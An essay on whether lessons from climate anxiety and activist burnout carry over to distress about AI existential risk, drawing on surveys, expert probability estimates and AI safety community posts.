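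An Australian climate organiser gives a more detailed account in Waging Nonviolence. After a decade of working up to 16 hours a day, the organiser's health collapsed, and for six months even 16 hours a week was a struggle. Fear had driven much of the work. Activism relieved the fear only for a while, so the organiser and many colleagues, who had no other way to deal with it, felt compelled to keep working.

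The organiser thinks that movements treat such collapses as personal failings when they are partly cultural, and wants movements to provide regular support before anyone breaks down. This is one person's account, but the survey in *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults* is consistent with it. The more active group felt more able to make a difference, individually and together, but reported worse mental health than the less active group, although the researchers had expected it to be better.

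### Similar advice about AI

Advice on distress about AI doom often resembles the climate advice without being based on it. Three posts on hope, action and burnout by people in or near AI safety cite no climate research. The writers draw on what they have seen and felt.

A December 2025 post on the EA Forum argues that burnout and depression in AI safety usually come from a lack of hope, not from overwork. Its author has known many people who took weeks or months off and came back with the same problem. The post advises readers to ask first whether their work has a realistic chance of helping, and to stop if it does not. It adds that people who feel hopeless about everything, not only AI, should suspect that depression is the cause. For people whose work is worthwhile but unlikely to succeed, it suggests choosing tasks they enjoy for their own sake, spending a few minutes a day imagining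 success, and seeking out hopeful company.

The climate evidence supports part of this. The advice to enjoy the process matches the first question from Scientist Rebellion, and some of the Swedish activists did leave because they had lost faith in what they were doing. But others left because they were exhausted, and the Australian organiser's long hours were clearly part of the problem. Anyone who assumes that hopelessness is the cause could miss a case of overwork.

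The post is also meant to make people feel more hopeful, whereas the Scientist Rebellion member wanted a hope that does not depend on optimism. In research by Sinclair and colleagues, imagining a good climate future did not measurably strengthen people's intentions to act, though it may still lift someone's mood. The author also suggests that readers might ask hopeless friends to talk less about their hopelessness around them, but many of the Swedish activists found such talk comforting.

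A volunteer with PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, puts more faith in action and calls it "the antidote to anxiety". The volunteer had grown steadily more afraid of extinction for about a year before breaking down in tears one evening. They then founded a local group in Phoenix, Arizona, and began by handing out flyers. They expected mockery, but most people were kind. A state representative drafted an AI transparency bill after a single meeting with them. The volunteer has hope without optimism, and still thinks it more likely than not that everyone will die soon.

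It is a less clear example of relief, because the volunteer reports being anxious when they act and depressed when they don't. The anxiety, though, is now about giving presentations and talking to people instead of the end of the world. They also tell other volunteers to rely on ordinary mental health care, and to put recovery first if they are in crisis or cannot sustain their activism. The British study found a similar mix of benefit and strain.

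An organiser at PauseAI US argues against living in constant alarm. The organiser thinks that people who try to keep the urgency of extinction in mind at all times feel as though they are fighting the threat, but that the feeling achieves nothing. It can even do harm, because they give up slow work, such as building up protests, and hope for a viral video instead. Some tell themselves they only have to hold out for three years, and become so burnt out that they start to see an upside to dying. The organiser rejects "heroic responsibility" and wants campaigners to live good lives while each contributes a small part to a long effort.

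The Australian organiser learned something similar from climate work, where panic also pushed people towards short-term plans and left them feeling that they had never done enough. Guilt and a sense of duty similarly wore out some of the Swedish activists. But the case for pacing oneself depends on having time. One commenter asked whether this meant nobody should work on the scenarios in which dangerous AI arrives soonest. The organiser doubted that the people who worry most about those scenarios were doing real work on them, and said that if nothing useful could be achieved within three years, people should turn to work that takes longer.

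## Where the comparison with climate change breaks down

Climate activists pace themselves for a struggle that may outlast them. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe within five years can't simply adopt the same pace, and the two dangers differ in other ways too.

### Degrees of warming and odds of survival

Climate damage can be more or less severe. If a campaign cuts eventual warming from 2.8°C to 2.7°C, fewer people die in heatwaves, even if governments miss their targets. Extinction from AI is all or nothing, so effort can only change how likely it is.

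Suppose a campaign for AI safety raises humanity's chance of survival from 10% to 11%. Out of 100 worlds that start out like ours, humanity would then survive in 11 instead of 10. The campaign doesn't affect the outcome in the other 99, because people would have survived anyway in 10 of them and died out anyway in 89. Even so, one more percentage point of survival for 8 billion people saves 80 million lives on average, before counting future generations.

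"Every fraction of a degree matters" has an AI counterpart, "every percentage point matters", which is just as good a reason to work but offers less comfort. Climate campaigners can see results, such as a closed coal plant and the carbon that stayed in the ground. AI campaigners may get a law passed, but if humanity survives they may never learn whether the law made the difference. The Stoic advice to judge yourself by whether you did your best therefore suits them better than advice to take heart from results.

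Fear of AI also covers outcomes short of extinction. In a discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that a takeover would have a 25% chance of leading to literal extinction within the following 300 years. Together these figures imply about a 9% chance of extinction by this route (0.35 × 0.25), so someone who takes the 35% to mean extinction overestimates that risk about fourfold. The lower figure is limited consolation, since Greenblatt also expects a takeover to kill about half of the people now alive.

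Where harm does come in degrees, people can prepare for it. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a campaigner, describes how climate advocates long avoided talking about adaptation because it sounded like surrender. Al Gore dismissed it in 1992 as "a kind of laziness", though he had changed his mind by 2008. The campaigner suspects that AI safety advocates neglect adaptation for the same reason. Societies can adapt to AI-assisted cyberattacks or job losses, but not to extinction, so this lesson is little help to people whose main fear is that everyone will die.

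Another of the campaigner's lessons concerns thresholds. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, says both debates centre on a point of no return. Many people in the climate movement came to treat 1.5°C of warming as that point, although scientists had described many separate thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, advocates had to explain hastily that they hadn't lost. The campaigner sees a similar fixation on the date when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, will arrive, but doubts that AI will turn from safe to dangerous overnight and recommends looking for preparations that would help in any scenario.

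The comparison with climate change can help a frightened person avoid treating a missed target or a new AI model as proof that all is lost. But it can't rule out a point of no return for AI. With climate change, preventing each further tenth of a degree of warming still reduces harm. If an AI system took permanent control, there would be no comparable way to limit the damage.

### No consensus to point to

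When Mann tells someone who has given up on the climate that it isn't too late, mainstream climate science supports him, and a counsellor can pass that on to a client. Nobody can offer the same correction to a client who expects AI to kill everyone, because expert estimates of that probability differ more than a hundredfold.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, opens by contrasting the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who considers it effectively zero. Estimates also differ between groups. The survey that Shlegeris was discussing covers 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, a mix of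 worried experts and sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction. Experts in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* considered a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares its audience at Harvard with AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

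| Who answered | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, range 5–95% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, no date given | Median 5% |
| Worried experts in the collaboration | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics in the collaboration | The same | 0.12% |
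| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The answers depend heavily on who is asked. The Harvard audience's median estimate before the event was about 50%, ten times the AI researchers' estimate. The summit's organisers warn that their respondents work on existential risk and probably already considered it serious.

Estimates of the risk from AI also have little evidence behind them. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk at 10–20% but says that anyone who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the percentages make opinions sound scientific when no data support them. The criticism is fair, but it applies to low estimates as much as high ones, so it can't show that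 people are safe.

In an EA Forum post, a content writer compared facing this disagreement as an outsider to "having received diagnoses from about 30 different doctors". She had looked for a moderate expert consensus and ended up spending every free moment collecting estimates.

In a common cognitive behavioural therapy exercise, clients weigh the evidence for a frightening thought, such as that a friend who hasn't texted back no longer likes them. Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-help site ClearerThinking.org, thinks this is unhelpful for people who have studied existential risk, because they have already weighed the evidence and still find it alarming. A counsellor can still question a client's certainty about disaster, since even the most pessimistic person at the summit gave humanity a 5% chance of avoiding it this century. They can also ask whether the client has read only pessimists,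 and can treat sleeplessness or compulsive reading without first settling how likely disaster is.

### Years instead of decades

*Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* says that AI dangers may materialise sooner than many climate impacts. The median summit attendee gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, and 22% of attendees gave it at least a 50% chance by 2030. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone "within the next decade" above 10%. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

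This weakens one of Solnit's grounds for hope, since a campaign can't succeed years later if humanity is already extinct. Her main argument, that nobody knows the outcome, doesn't depend on the timescale. Scientist Rebellion's question about how to keep going for at least another decade also needs changing, since some people don't expect to have a decade.

People who think little time is left might conclude that they should work as hard as they can. Suppose someone works 20% harder than they can sustain, collapses after 30 months and can't work for the next six. Over three years they do 36 months' worth of work (30 × 1.2), the same as at a steady pace. If they need a year to recover, they then fall behind. Over a single year they do more than at a steady pace, 14.4 months' work instead of 12, because the year ends before they collapse. Even that advantage assumes that tired people work as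 well as rested ones.

Sprinting therefore makes sense only for someone confident of a very short deadline, and even well-known pessimists are less confident than that. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive before 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2195. Someone unsure of the date can do the most urgent work first while keeping to hours they could sustain for years.

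### A few companies and a person's sense of agency

Billions of people emit carbon, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI. *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that this may make AI the more tractable problem, since only those companies and a dozen or two states matter, at least for now.

AI risk may not feel more tractable to an individual than climate change. People who worry about the climate can fly less or eat less meat, but no comparable household habit slows frontier AI. People who worry about AI also have less reason for guilt, unless they work for a company developing it. But having something to do at home doesn't seem to spare people from feeling helpless about the climate. *Climate Anxiety Among Undergraduates at an R1 University in the United States* (Watt, 2026) surveyed 547 students and found powerlessness among their most common responses. The limited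 evidence that action protects mental health also concerns collective action, not private habits.

Campaigning with others may transfer better to AI, because there are fewer decision-makers to influence. People without technical skills can also do it. The content writer was sure she would never solve alignment with her school maths. But when summit attendees chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, advocacy and policy came near the top, and only 15% chose technical safety research.

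Influence over AI is very uneven, however. An engineer at a leading AI company may have more influence over AI than any single climate campaigner has over climate change, while most people can only vote and speak out. This concentration of influence may also be temporary. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at the think tank GovAI who argue that controlling which systems get built becomes harder as the number of developers grows.

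### The benefits people hope for

The same campaigner thinks AI's benefits make restraint far harder to argue for, since nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. This overstates the contrast a little, because fossil fuels brought heating, transport and industry to billions of people. But wind and solar power can now replace much of that energy, whereas a patient hoping AI will find a cure may have no other hope. People who campaign for a delay have to accept that it could also lead to deaths.

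This makes Miller's advice to rouse moral outrage harder to act on, since many of the people building AI sincerely expect to do good. A person may also both dread AI and long for its possible benefits. Practical anxiety, which prompts people to think through a hard choice, suits this conflict better than outrage.

The public seems easier to persuade than campaigners fear. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans are optimistic about scientific advances from AI but want to slow its development without stopping it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Companies and governments competing for the benefits may be harder to persuade. The advice to ask for particular policies still applies, because people can support a safety standard without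 giving up hope of a cure from AI.

### Who else is worried

Climate anxiety has a name, a research literature and support groups, while the coach's clients in AI safety struggled to find anyone outside the field who understood. That is changing. In the Quinnipiac poll, published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) quotes a Silicon Valley therapist who now regularly hears fears about AI, even from clients outside the technology industry.

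People who have kept quiet because they expected ridicule are now more likely to find a sympathetic listener. But people who tell a pollster they are "somewhat concerned" are describing something much milder than dread. In the same poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and only 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. A friend who worries about fraud or jobs may still be baffled by a fear of extinction. Party politics may matter as well. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious.

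Ramaiz, a clinician, writes in *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers* (2026) that few colleagues understand the circumstances of clients who are AI researchers, and that no training in working with them seems to exist. Ramaiz plans to offer therapists two free online classes in January 2027 and then publish a directory of those who complete them.

The climate activists' advice to find people who share the worry still holds, and it is becoming easier to follow. Wider recognition won't end dismissal, though, since many young people in the ten-country survey had been dismissed even when they worried about climate change.

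### A rival comparison with early-career academia

For people who work in AI safety, their jobs may cause as much distress as the danger from AI. The comparison with climate change depends on the danger causing most of the distress.

In 2026 Greenberg's team surveyed about 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes they considered important. The median respondent reported six psychological problems. Just over half (52%) said these problems made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The most common problem was difficulty switching off from work (68%), followed by impostor syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Loneliness (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), trouble with other people (28%) and fear of death (22%) were less common. Few respondents appeared to have a clinical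 disorder. Most were still functioning but found it hard to rest and stay motivated.

With so few respondents, each percentage could be off by about ten points even if the sample had been random, and people with problems may have been more likely to answer. The published figures also don't separate AI safety from causes such as animal welfare, where nobody expects human extinction.

A commenter on the EA Forum objected that the results look much like those for early-career academics, and used an AI model to find figures for comparison:

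| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | PhD students and postdocs |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off | 68% | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Impostor syndrome | 60% | 42% often had impostor thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% had symptoms of an anxiety disorder in one study; 17% had clinically significant symptoms in another |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24–27% had symptoms of depression |
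| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving because of their mental health |

The commenter suspects that AI safety has reproduced a familiar kind of workplace, with long hours, perfectionism, competition for status and uncertain careers. The commenter distrusts the explanation that the strain comes from the importance of the work, because it is more flattering. The figures can't settle this because the studies asked different questions. Some of the academic studies counted people whose symptoms passed a clinical threshold, which is stricter than asking whether someone has a problem with anxiety.

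Another commenter replied that academics suffer from low pay, too many candidates and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If rates of mental health problems are similar anyway, something else must be distressing people in AI safety, perhaps constant thought about catastrophe. The commenter also pointed out that universities have known about their mental health crisis for decades without solving it, so they may have few remedies to offer.

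A third commenter disputed the claim about secure jobs. By one estimate, organisations devoted to AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. One projection for 2026 was 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places. The figures aren't directly comparable, since one counts staff at a given time and the other counts places over a year, but they suggest that temporary work is common. Many fellowships last only a few months, after which people must apply for another grant, fellowship or job. The commenter accepted that fear of catastrophe could still contribute, and that some fellowships pay well.

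The comparison with academia is plausible for people who work in AI safety. Trouble switching off was three times as common as fear of death, as one would expect if working conditions caused much of the distress, although people may also struggle to stop working because they think the world is in danger. A larger survey could help distinguish these explanations by comparing people on permanent and temporary contracts who hold similar views about the risk. Longer contracts and firmer limits on hours would be worth trying whichever explanation is right. The comparison does not explain the distress of the content writer, who had no job in AI safety.

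### Parallels that are hard to use

*What AI governance can learn from climate*, an EA Forum post by Schwab, argues that AI policy is ignoring what climate policy has learned, while moving faster and with less time to act. Schwab later drew three lessons: make tests of dangerous capabilities legally binding, design treaties so that countries lose something by leaving, and campaign through existing political networks. The first two are for lawmakers and diplomats, but an anxious individual could use the third by joining an established group instead of starting one.

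Schwab was replying to a reader who works on climate. The reader thought many of the parallels were true but saw few "actionable implications" in them. To the reader, they were mostly discouraging evidence of how hard it is to act wisely on a fast-moving problem.
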